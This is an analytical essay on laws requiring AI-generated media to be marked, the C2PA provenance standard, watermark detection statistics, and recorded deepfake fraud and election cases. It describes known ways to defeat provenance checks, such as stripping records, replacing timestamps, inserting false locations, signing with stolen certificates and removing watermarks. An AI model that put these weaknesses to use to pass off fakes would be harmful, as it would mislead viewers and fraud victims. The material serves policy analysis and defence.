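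Every AI generator open to the public in California must now put a hidden mark in its images, video and audio. The law previously applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The mark must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible, and providers must offer a free tool that reads it. The marking requirement doesn't cover text or minor edits such as cropping.

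SB 942 had also required providers to let users add a visible label, but SB 1000 removed this option. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, even when it isn't. A civil society group objected that visible labels are the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from, while the trade group TechNet called them unfeasible. The option offered little protection against deliberate deception, because the person making the fake would have had to choose to add the label.

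From 1 January 2027, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (AGORA, 2025) requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data in a widely adopted format and show users what they find, and bars them from knowingly removing it. From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that does not add the required marks.

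The hosting rule covers part of a problem that the EU leaves alone by exempting component suppliers. It should make unmarked generators somewhat harder to find. But it can't recall copies people have already downloaded, and someone with the code can often delete the part that adds the mark. An earlier version of AB 853 would also have banned tools designed mainly to remove marks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The enacted text has no such ban.

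Three of the cases that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes show which harms these duties could reach:

- Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording of a candidate boasting about rigging the vote went viral. A platform could have labelled it, if the generator had marked it.
- A company in Hong Kong lost $25.6 million after fraudsters impersonated its chief financial officer and other colleagues on a video call. California's platform duties wouldn't apply to such a call.
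- At a California middle school, students circulated fake nude images of 16 classmates. A label might tell viewers that the images were fake, but would leave them in circulation.

The committee nevertheless writes that many problems with deepfakes could be solved if there were "a reliable way to identify GenAI content". That is plausible for the Slovak recording but much less so for the images of the students. The Office of Senator Josh Becker is more cautious in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), where it acknowledges that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud.

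The Act also puts no duty on people who post deceptive content, so someone who strips the mark from a fake and posts it breaks none of the duties described here. The state attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, but only from the companies and others that the Act regulates.

### Election deepfakes and the right to satire

Election deepfake laws do target the people who spread the deepfakes. By the end of 2025, more than half of US states had such a law. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to create a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. Washington State lets candidates sue over synthetic media in election advertising, but a clear disclosure is a defence.

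Labels suit election deception better than any other harm in these laws, because the content is public and voters can disregard a recording they know is fake. But of the people who might spread a fake recording, only a rival campaign is easy to find and fine.

California passed three election deepfake laws in 2024. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content in the 120 days before a vote if they acted with malice, meaning that they knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content. AB 2355 requires campaign committees to disclose AI use in their advertisements.

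Christopher Kohls challenged the first of these laws the day it was signed. He had made a video in which Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, appeared to call herself a "diversity hire" in a cloned voice. Kohls had labelled it a parody in the title, but Elon Musk reposted it without that label and said two days later that it was satire. AB 2839 would have required Kohls to include a notice that the video had been manipulated for satire or parody, in lettering at least as large as the largest other text in the video.

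California argued that it had a compelling interest in fair elections and that AB 2839 targeted knowing or reckless falsehoods that could do real harm. It defended the required notice as a way to let satire circulate without misleading voters. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento accepted that the interest was strong but blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". At that stage he left in place a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only content.

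Mendez found that the satire label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video and obscured the joke. More fundamentally, it would have forced satirists to deliver a message against their will, which the First Amendment generally forbids. He thought California could rely more on rebuttals and existing laws, such as those against defamation.

The state can reasonably argue that other remedies are too slow. If a convincing fake appears the night before a vote, a rebuttal may come too late, and a defamation case certainly will. Musk's repost also shows how easily a parody can lose the context that identifies it as parody. But a notice large enough to stay visible through every repost may spoil the parody. The EU's lighter disclosure rule for satire avoids much of Mendez's first objection, but it wouldn't answer the second, because even a small compulsory notice is compelled speech.

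In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. That meant he didn't need to decide whether AB 2655 violated free speech. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described both laws as blocked in June 2026. The rulings did not affect AB 2355, but it binds only campaign committees, which are registered with the state and comparatively easy to hold to account.

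The rulings don't decide whether platforms must obey AB 853. Its duty to show users the data in a file looks easier to defend than a duty to judge whether a post is deceptive, but a platform could still argue that California is forcing it to speak.

### How the duties compare

AB 2839 stands for the election laws in this table because it is the one that the court examined most closely.

| | China | India | California's AI Transparency Act | AB 2839 (struck down) |
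|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | False information, damage to rights and the public interest | Deception, loss of privacy, threats to national integrity | Misinformation, fraud, extortion | Deception of voters |
| Who must act | Generators, platforms, app stores, uploaders | Generators, platforms, uploaders | Generators, platforms, model-hosting sites, camera makers | Anyone who distributes the content |
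| What triggers the duty | AI generation; likely confusion for visible labels | Realistic sound or images of a person or event | AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio | Deceptive content about an election, near the vote |
| Main exemptions | Visible label, if the user asks and the provider keeps logs | Routine edits, honest documents, accessibility aids | Minor edits, some video games; assistive technology until 2029 | Labelled satire |
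| Consequences | Penalties under other laws | Loss of safe harbour for platforms; suspension or prosecution for users | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Court orders and damages |
| Must platforms look for unmarked AI content? | In effect, yes | Yes, before publication | No | No |
| Must cameras certify real content? | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |

India's rules assume the most about detectors, because the largest platforms must check users' declarations before anything goes online. China's "suspected" notice better reflects the quality of the evidence. But China's measures don't specify how thoroughly a platform must check or how many errors are acceptable, and a platform has to add the notice only once it has found something, so one with a poor detector might have little to label. California only requires platforms to read standard provenance data, which avoids false alarms from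 detectors but lets fakes without that data through with no notice.

California's marking duty, like the EU's, is defined widely enough to cover an AI-made birthday card as well as a faked speech. A technically correct mark can still mislead. Disability Rights California warned that some people with conditions such as ALS speak through AI voices, and that labelling their words as synthetic could misrepresent them and reveal a disability. The legislature exempted assistive technology until 2029. After that, the hidden mark must record whether the system was designed mainly for assistive use.

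India's narrower definition should mean fewer harmless items are labelled, but someone has to judge whether each item looks real. According to ThePrint's report on the ministry's FAQ, "not every AI-assisted creation or editing" counts. AB 2839 went further and required a judgment about deception and likely harm, which is much closer to deciding what people may say about politics.

Only California requires cameras to help certify authentic content. Devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must, where technically feasible, record the manufacturer, the device and the time in each file by default. The Senate Judiciary Committee says the purpose is to create "a paper trail of authenticity", and warns that people may dismiss real evidence as fake. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, objected that the state was legislating before the tools needed to comply were widely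 available. The legislature delayed the camera requirements until 2028, and older phones, which the rule doesn't cover, will remain in use for years after that.

### Removing content instead of labelling it

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, covers sexual images published without the consent of the person shown. It applies to real photographs and to "digital forgeries", meaning computer-made or altered images that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from authentic ones. Publishing a forgery of an adult is punishable by up to two years in prison. Prosecutors must show, among other things, that the publisher acted knowingly and without consent, and either intended to cause harm or caused it. For images of minors, the maximum is three years and the intent requirement is different.

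Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to give victims a way to report these images. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

The threat model is quite different here. The law protects the person in the picture, and it depends on the platform deciding to remove the image. Nobody has to notice or interpret a label. It also doesn't matter whether the attacker's generator adds a watermark, since the victim can report an unmarked image just as easily.

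This approach requires victims to find the images, and an altered copy may need another report. A short deadline also encourages platforms to remove material before investigating it, and the Act protects them from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith. The risk of wrongful removal would be much larger if the same procedure applied to political speech, because a candidate could use it to suppress a genuine recording.

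The Act has no exception for forgeries that carry an AI label. But it defines forgeries as indistinguishable from authentic images, so a defendant might argue that a picture with a prominent "AI" notice across it is not a forgery. If a court agreed, publishers could avoid liability under the Act by adding a label that does not help the person depicted.

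## What the technical standards protect against

Laws leave most of the technical detail to standards bodies. One such body, C2PA, publishes a list of the attacks it expects, which legislators seldom do. Its *Security Considerations* covers attacks on the provenance system, and its *Harms Modelling* covers harm the system itself might do to people. Shostack + Friends' *C2PA Threat Modeling*, an outside review, describes *Security Considerations* as "pretty much a threat model".

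### The attackers C2PA has in mind

In version 2.2 of *Security Considerations*, C2PA assumes that attackers can obtain any public file and its record, use signing software like any other customer, and publish to a large audience. It also assumes that they don't start with anyone else's private signing key but may try to steal one. It excludes attacks by quantum computers and attacks that first break into a viewer's device through unrelated software.

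The technical standards have a much narrower aim than the laws. C2PA writes that its threat model "assumes the pivotal goal is compromise of C2PA provenance", so it is meant to protect the provenance record. Under that model, fooling a million people with an unsigned video is not an attack on the system.

### How a record exposes tampering

C2PA (2025) explains the parts of a record in a paper answering common questions about the standard. For a photograph, they work together like this:

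1. The camera computes a hash of the picture and puts it in the record. This ties the record to that one file.
2. The camera adds statements about the file, called *assertions*, such as "created" or "edited".
3. It lists a hash of each assertion in a *claim* and signs the claim with its private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the owner of the key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that they have reached the right site.
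5. Later, a checker recomputes the hashes, tests the signature and looks for the certificate authority on C2PA's *trust list* of approved authorities.

The checker can return two kinds of positive result. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), "valid" means the record is intact, and "trusted" means the signer is also on the trust list. A signer nobody has vetted can therefore produce a valid record.

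Different kinds of tampering fail at different steps:

| What someone does | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the picture | The picture no longer matches its hash |
| Changes an assertion | The assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim |
| Changes the claim | The signature fails |
| Moves the record to another picture | The new picture doesn't match the hash |
| Replaces the record and signs with a different key | The record may pass, but it names a different signer |
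| Deletes the whole record | Nothing |

The last row is the largest gap, and C2PA states that the standard does not offer "any protection against the complete removal of C2PA manifests". Every check compares the file with its record, so without a record there is nothing to compare. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent".

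Better cryptography can't make a missing provenance record suspicious. That would require nearly every genuine file to have one, and C2PA designed its standard to be optional. C2PA suggests keeping copies of the records online, so that software can recover a lost record using a watermark or the content itself.

### What a valid signature proves

If every check passes, the viewer knows which key signed the record and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since. From version 2.0 of the standard (January 2024) onwards, that key belongs to a device or software, not a person or organisation. A valid record on a news photograph may show which make of camera signed it. The photographer's name is optional, and C2PA doesn't define how to verify it.

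A C2PA signature doesn't prove that the scene in a photo was real or that the provenance record is accurate. In one of C2PA's examples, someone photographs a picture on a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs the photo, and viewers mistake it for a photo of a real event. In another, an attacker misuses a legitimate editing tool to add misleading statements to a provenance record, which the tool then signs as usual.

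In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA standard and tested products that use it. They concluded that C2PA meets neither of its two stated security goals, which are to detect tampering with the provenance record and to detect tampering with the protected parts of the file.

A certificate authority can revoke, or cancel, a certificate after a theft or a security failure, but checkers don't have to look for revoked certificates. After someone showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one approved checker still reported the image's signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

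They also found that attackers can replace a record's timestamp without detection. C2PA's own threat list includes this attack and gives the example of a recorded statement that seems to come after an event it preceded. Some records also expire. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

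C2PA had argued the year before that certificates of this type have worked well for decades, and that adding a trusted timestamp keeps a record valid after its certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that the underlying cryptography is sound, but blame the weaknesses on the way C2PA has put it together. Some weaknesses come from attempts to protect privacy. For example, the standard lets a camera leave location data outside the signature so that people can delete it, but this also lets someone insert a false location.

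The two sides also disagree about certification. C2PA's conformance programme had approved 54 products from 31 companies by May 2026, and C2PA says approval gives buyers an independent signal that a product is sound. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that approval rests largely on what companies report about themselves. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures until it improves. Most of these faults look fixable. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, although version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. But even a perfect implementation would still sign a photograph of a picture on a television screen.

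### What a watermark detector can show

A watermark detector tests whether content contains a particular pattern. A positive result is good evidence that a system using that pattern produced or altered the file. It doesn't show how much of the content AI changed, or whether someone has edited the file since.

A detector can usually find only the watermark it was built for. Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta, hides a string of 256 bits (ones and zeros) in an image. Its decoder reads 256 bits back out and counts how many match the expected string. A decoder built for another company's watermark would look for a different pattern and normally find nothing. Companies can avoid this by sharing a system, as OpenAI does by using Google DeepMind's SynthID.

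Publishing all the detectors would make checking easier but would also help attackers. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media using Open Standards-based Metadata* (2024) notes that watermark security typically depends on keeping the technology secret. In the design it proposes, the watermark therefore holds only the address of a signed record, and the checker trusts the record's signature rather than the watermark.

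Young and colleagues warn that someone with free access to a detector may be able to work out how the watermark functions. They recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks, before a company opens its detector to the public. The EU's Code of Practice is harder to follow as a result, because it asks companies both to resist deliberate attacks and to offer the public free detection.

Watermark detection is statistical, so it needs a threshold for how close a match must be. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) used Pixel Seal on 500 AI images and counted the watermark as present if more than 75% of the bits matched. Unmarked images matched on 50.2% of bits on average, about what chance would produce. Marked images averaged 99.9%, and even after cropping and resizing, the lowest match was 90.2%.

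Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other:

- At 95%, the detector would have missed at least one of the cropped images.
- At 60%, it would sometimes flag unmarked images by luck. If each bit behaves like a fair coin flip, about one unmarked image in 1,400 would match on at least 154 of the 256 bits. That is roughly 700 false alarms per million images.
- At 75%, the same calculation gives less than one false alarm in a trillion.

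The threshold was easy to choose here because the two groups of images scored far apart. With a weaker watermark or heavier editing, the scores of marked images fall towards 50%, and eventually no threshold avoids both errors.

Watermarks survive cropping more easily than deliberate attacks. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost completely with little damage to the image or sound. They consider California's requirement that marks be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" technically infeasible, though the law asks for this only as far as is feasible. Attackers can also forge watermarks.

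### What combining the methods adds

Because records and watermarks fail in different ways, the usual proposal is to use both, and Microsoft's study examined how much this helps.

Young and colleagues considered content that a secure online service generates, signs and watermarks. The service also stores a *fingerprint*, a short code computed from the content that stays the same after minor edits. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from the three methods. Only 20 of these gave high confidence about where the file came from, and all 20 followed one of two routes:

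- The signed record is still attached, and the file matches its hash.
- The record is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the file matches the hash in that copy.

The 20 out of 60 counts possible outcomes and doesn't measure how often each occurs. Young and colleagues expect that most files will have nothing for a checker to find until C2PA is more common. They also conclude that fingerprints can't provide high confidence, because two different files can share one. They recommend fingerprints for investigators who can compare the files by eye.

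In both routes the hash provides the proof, and the watermark only helps the checker find it. This limits the combination's use for ordinary copies. If someone takes a screenshot of the AI picture of a flooded high street, the watermark may survive, but the screenshot is a new file and won't match the hash. Young and colleagues would class the result as low confidence, and they suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results.

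This would prevent some false labels but would also leave many AI images unlabelled even though a machine had recognised them. Which error is worse depends on the picture. A false "AI" label on a genuine photograph of a war crime could help the perpetrators, while a missing label on a faked flood could send people fleeing needlessly. The transparency laws focus mostly on missing labels.

### False assurance

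Young and colleagues are especially concerned about attacks that make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. They describe three:

| Attack | What a viewer might conclude | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine photograph gets a trivial AI edit, which its record accurately reports | The whole picture is fake | Show the original and where the edit is |
| An AI image gets a record, signed with a stolen certificate, stating that a camera took it | The picture is real | Keep the list of trusted signers up to date |
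| Someone changes the date in ordinary, unsigned metadata | An old disaster is happening now | Don't display unsigned metadata |

In the first case, viewers can be misled without any forgery. The label "modified with AI" is correct, but it doesn't show them that the edit was trivial. To fix this, platforms would have to show more detail than a short label can hold, and viewers would have to look at it.

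The remedy for stolen certificates works only if somebody notices the theft and checkers then act on it. The Nikon case suggests that checkers may not do so.

Records made on personal devices are a more general source of false assurance. The owner of a home computer can interfere with the software that signs content, whereas in a data centre the company that signs the content also controls the computers. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline device can't give high-confidence results unless it has special secure hardware. Phones can come closer to that level of confidence than home computers can. C2PA certificates can now state how secure the signing device was, but there is no agreed way to show this to viewers, so a weak record and a strong one could look the same on a social media post.

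Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success, so Microsoft's account of these limits is more persuasive than a competitor's would be.

### When the record and the watermark disagree

A file can have a valid record that doesn't mention AI and a watermark indicating that AI made it. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a record checker and a watermark detector normally work separately, so each can report success without revealing the conflict. They sort files into four states:

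| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid record** | No evidence either way | The watermark is the only evidence |
| **Valid record** | The record is the only evidence | The two agree if the record discloses AI, and conflict if it doesn't |

A public tool for reading Content Credentials did not detect these conflicts. It showed the same AI image as AI-generated or as edited by a human, depending only on the attached record. It did display a warning that the signer was unrecognised, because the researchers had signed with their own certificate.

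In the joint check that Nemecek and colleagues propose, software reads the record, runs the watermark detector and flags the file if the watermark indicates AI but the record doesn't. They tested it on 3,500 files made from their 500 images, including 2,000 with a conflict. Some had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The check classified every file correctly.

The researchers got that perfect score under favourable conditions, since they controlled both the watermark and the detector and used only one strong watermark. They also didn't test files with a valid record and no watermark, which is the state a genuine photograph from a C2PA camera should be in, so the results don't show how often the check would wrongly flag a real photographer's work.

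A conflict also doesn't show which signal is wrong. Nemecek and colleagues call such a file an "authenticated fake", but a forged watermark on a real photograph would produce the same conflict. If an attacker removes the watermark, the conflict disappears and only the misleading record remains, which Nemecek and colleagues consider more dangerous than the conflict itself. The joint check is still worth having, since it takes little extra work where a platform can already run both tools, but platforms should investigate a flagged file before labelling it.

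### Harm that provenance can do

A provenance record that helps people trust a photograph can also help someone find the photographer. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes the C2PA standard as supplying "shareable data and trust signals about media and its creators". C2PA has considered these dangers in some detail, but the harms it lists are mostly predictions based on experience with other technologies, not recorded cases involving Content Credentials.

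Suppose a witness films a violent police operation with a phone that signs its videos. C2PA warns that if few other devices use the same certificate, someone could collect other files signed with it and work out who owns the phone. Anyone who seized the phone might also be able to confirm that it signed the video. C2PA suggests giving many devices the same certificate, or having a device use each certificate only once. A news organisation can also remove the witness's record and sign a new one, but its audience then has to trust the organisation about where the video came from.

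Deleting sensitive details from a record may not keep them private. In *Harms Modelling*, C2PA notes that if an online store keeps an earlier version, someone might find it by looking up the content. So the stores that help restore a record after an attacker removes it can also expose details that a source removed for safety.

Provenance records can also put viewers at risk. Some load material from a remote server when opened, and whoever runs the server can log the viewer's internet address. C2PA points out that this could endanger people in countries that prosecute them for what they view. It recommends either asking users before loading the material or fetching it through a trusted intermediary.

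C2PA (2024) also lists possible harms from governments and AI companies. Governments could require journalists to identify themselves in their records, or search for everything people recorded in a particular place. AI companies could put users' personal details into the records of what they generate. C2PA mainly responds that the standard is optional and that, since version 2.0, its standard assertions can't contain explicit personal information. But a legislature can make an optional standard compulsory. California will require new cameras to record the device and the time by default from 2028, and China already requires a reference number in the metadata of AI content.

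Other people may be unable to get credentials at all. C2PA lists people with old phones, people who can't afford the tools, and speakers of languages that software companies neglect. For security, the standard has also required anyone who wants to sign to have a certificate from an approved authority since version 2.0, which C2PA acknowledges may be a barrier for small media organisations.

How much this matters depends on how people treat content without credentials, and C2PA's advice on that is inconsistent. In *Harms Modelling*, C2PA writes that missing credentials don't mean content is untrustworthy, since some creators have legitimate reasons not to use them. In its 2026 guidance for organisations, it advises readers to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". That is good advice for a newspaper whose photographers always sign their work, but if the public followed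 it, it would cast doubt on nearly every genuine photograph now in circulation.

### Generators that don't cooperate

Marking AI content works only if the people who build or run the generator cooperate. C2PA's list of threats includes tools that don't record their use of AI. C2PA's guidance explains how a tool should record this, but it can't force anyone to follow the guidance.

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can enforce marking, because users receive only the marked file. Users who download an open model control the whole process, so they can turn marking off. Nemecek and colleagues switched off the watermark built into Stable Diffusion XL, an open model, to get unmarked images for their experiment. Young and colleagues fall back on AI detectors, which make errors, as the main defence against hostile use of open models.

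Supporters of marking can reply that most people aren't determined attackers. Someone who makes a fake flood picture as a joke will probably use whatever app is on their phone, and the strangers who later share it as news have no reason to tamper with it. If the watermark survives, the platform has a chance to correct them. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, to defeat records, watermarks and fingerprints, but they think these methods can help trace content from hobbyists and other unsophisticated attackers.

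This is a good reason to mark content from popular generators, even though it means giving up the idea that marking can stop a capable adversary. It also applies more to some harms than others. Microsoft's team compared the methods across 14 kinds of risk, including disinformation, phishing and non-consensual sexual images. Young and colleagues report that for some of these risks the expected benefit was low whichever method they considered, but they don't say which risks. The value of marking therefore depends heavily on how much harm comes from careless people with ordinary tools, and only records of actual misuse can show how much that is.

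## What recorded cases of misuse look like

Supporters of marking expect it to work mainly against people who use popular tools and don't try to hide that they used AI. Collections of real cases show that most people who misuse AI have little technical skill. But many of their schemes run through channels where nobody would see a label, or would work about as well without AI.

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyses 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The team, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, found the cases through keyword searches of the news and software that monitors social media, blogs and news sites. In nearly nine cases out of ten, people used a generator's ordinary features rather than attacking the AI system itself. The most common goal was influencing public opinion (27%), followed by making money, for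 instance from mass-produced books (21%), and fraud (18%). The shares count each tactic in a case separately, so a case that combined several tactics is counted more than once.

Marking can help against misuse by unskilled people only if they use generators that add marks. Choosing a voice cloner that adds none takes no skill, and the counts of recorded cases don't show how often people chose one.

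The AI Incident Database, a public archive compiled largely from news reports, has more recent cases. According to TechRound, Cybernews analysed 346 incidents from 2025 and found that 179 involved fake audio, images or video. Of the 346, 132 were frauds, and 107 of those used deepfakes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) classes 27 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 as scams and impersonation, 25 as political influence and 12 as synthetic sexual images. Most of the rest, such as robotaxi crashes, have nothing to do with synthetic media.

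Atherton warns that these numbers don't show how often misuse occurs. Fourteen of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about its election and then searched the local press for older cases.

### Four kinds of case

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case of AI use that WIRED had collected from elections in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Another four were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts to mislead people about politics. So fewer than half of the cases were the kind that election deepfake laws are meant to prevent.

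Sorting cases by what a label could have done gives four groups, shown here with examples from that review and from Atherton's list:

| Kind of case | Example | Could a label have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed AI content that deceives the public | An AI-made image reportedly misled officials in Daejeon, South Korea, who were searching for an escaped wolf | Yes, if they saw it before acting on the picture |
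| Fraud over a private channel | Scammers reportedly cloned a daughter's voice to defraud her mother with a fake kidnapping call | No, because no platform was there to display one |
| Cheap fake | Someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory | No, because the clip had no AI mark to read |
| No attempt to deceive | A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed his remarks and openly used a clone of his own voice to read them | No, because voters already knew |

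The last group also includes obviously artificial propaganda and sexual deepfakes that viewers know are fake. Both can do harm without deceiving anyone.

### Election fakes

Some of the Kosovo entries fit the assumptions behind labelling rules well. They include AI-made airport scenes of emigrants supporting or opposing the politician Albin Kurti, TikTok clips styled as television news, and fake street interviews before the June 2026 election. The content was public, and a viewer who learned that the airport crowd didn't exist would have good reason to ignore the scene. Many of the people shown may be invented, but the European Commission's broad reading of "existing" would cover them too.

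A label is less useful when the problem with the content isn't that AI made it. Marchal and colleagues describe consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff who used AI to invent favourable news stories for her campaign website. The stories would have been just as false if a person had written them.

For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. If they are right, a determined propagandist could afford to make similar content without AI, even if the marking of AI content were perfect.

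Time and the need for an accomplice can also be obstacles. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. Hiring an impersonator would probably have taken longer, and the impersonator might have refused or told someone. AI may therefore matter most to people who act on impulse or have little time before a vote.

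The fake Biden recording reached voters by telephone, so no platform could have labelled it. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) notes that investigators traced it through reporting and subpoenas, without needing a watermark. The US communications regulator fined the consultant behind the recording $6 million.

Raza finds no documented case in which a synthetic video decided a national election in 2024. This is limited evidence of safety, because it is very hard to establish what decided an election. Raza's claim also covers only video, so it excludes the faked audio of the Slovak candidate.

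### Misleading media made without AI

Cheap fakes seem to be much more common than deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, a US education group, which counted seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-generated items in misinformation about the 2024 US election. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten cheap fakes for every AI-generated item, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

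If seven of these fakes are made without AI for every one made with it, labels on every AI-generated item would reach one in eight of them, and if the ratio is 20 to one, fewer than one in 20.

These ratios count items, not viewers, so one popular deepfake could reach more people than many obscure cheap fakes. They also depend on what fact-checkers chose to check. They date from 2024, when convincing AI video was harder to make, so they may have fallen since, although better generators don't make old footage with a false caption any less effective.

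Some falsehoods spread without fabricated media. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive two of the largest falsehoods in the last weeks of the 2024 US campaign, a story about people eating pets and claims about hurricane relief.

India's labelling rules and the EU's Digital Services Act can apply to a clip altered by hand, so they suit the edited Gandhi speech better than a rule about AI would. But a platform still has to notice the edit, even though the clip carries no marking.

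### Fraud that starts in public

The most detailed recent figures on fraud come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, 22,364 complaints were related to AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

A complaint counts as "AI related" if it merely refers to AI, so the figure would include someone who lost money to a bogus "AI trading" fund even if the fraudsters used no AI. The FBI also says many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The figure could therefore overstate or understate AI-enabled fraud. It covers chatbot-written messages as well as fake voices and faces.

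Investment scams account for $632 million of the losses, or about 71%. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, account for just over $5 million. Raza cites the FBI's annual reports for billions in losses from synthetic-media fraud, and calls voice-clone scams the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported loss. The 2025 figures don't support either claim, because the total is below $1 billion and the category is too new to show a trend. Still, a few thousand dollars can matter more to a family than millions do to a company, and voice-clone calls may be badly under-reported.

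The typical investment scam, as the FBI describes it, moves from public to private:

1. The victim sees an advertisement or social media post, or receives a message. It may include an AI-generated video of a celebrity.
2. The scammers quickly move the conversation to a messaging app, where AI can help them write to thousands of people at once.
3. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which displays invented profits.
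4. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, and then disappear.

A label can work only on the first advertisement, but it is still worth having there because many recorded scams start with one. At least five of the 27 scam entries in Atherton's list involve advertisements or Facebook posts. In one, a man in Somerset, England, reportedly lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake of the consumer journalist Martin Lewis. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of deepfake detection by people with different hearing abilities, cites a database entry on advertisements used to defraud 5,000 Swedish investors of 500 million kronor.

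A platform that recognises a fake Martin Lewis selling cryptocurrency should remove the advertisement instead of adding the same "AI" notice that an honest advertisement might carry. A marking would be most useful here if it alerted the platform's fraud team, and viewers would not see that alert.

### A fraud on a video call

The Hong Kong fraud that California's legislators cited was carried out entirely in private. The victim was Arup, a British engineering company, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) dates the fraud to January 2024.

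1. The fraudsters prepared AI imitations of Arup's chief financial officer and other colleagues. A generator that complied with today's EU rules would have marked them, but the fraudsters could have chosen one that didn't.

2. They held a video conference with an employee who worked in finance. According to Raza, every other participant was synthetic. A watermark might have survived the compression of the call, but only if the conferencing software had looked for it could anyone have received a warning. There was no post to label.

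3. The employee took the faces and voices as proof of identity. A public detector is of little use to someone who has no suspicions. Even a suspicious employee would have had to record part of the call, upload it and wait for a result while the supposed executives gave instructions.

4. The employee authorised transfers of about $25.6 million. A bank reviewing them would have had payment instructions to look at and no video to test.

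5. The employee suspected fraud only after the money had gone, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025). At this point a detector could have examined a recording, if anyone had made one, and a watermark might have helped police identify the generator.

So a marking could have prevented the loss only if the fraudsters had used a generator that added one and the software had checked for it during the call. Phoning the chief financial officer on a known number would have worked whatever tools the fraudsters used. Requiring a second person who wasn't on the call to approve large payments might also have worked.

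One or two large cases can dominate a year's total, so average losses can mislead. Arup's loss comes close to the $30 million that US businesses reported losing in 2025 to AI-related business email compromise, the FBI's category for this kind of payment fraud.

### Checks on the call itself

Phones and conferencing software could run their own detectors, which would help protect private channels without needing the fraudster to mark anything. Raza recommends research on this because a listener can't use signed records to answer the question "is this audio stream on my phone call my daughter". A useful detector would have to work within seconds on sound that the telephone network has compressed and sometimes partly lost. It would also need to compare the voice with samples of the person the caller claims to be.

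There is little evidence yet that deepfakes can be detected reliably during live scam calls. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 111 dealt with audio, nearly all of it recorded in advance, and none dealt mainly with live scams. None of the 13 widely cited test sets covered real-time conditions, and Raza notes that no test set yet reproduces the conditions of a real scam call. The sample under-represents security conferences, so some relevant work may be missing.

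False alarms would be a serious problem because scam calls that use cloned voices are rare. Suppose one call in 100,000 used a cloned voice, and a detector caught it but also wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls. The detector would give about 1,000 false warnings for every correct one, and most people would soon turn it off.

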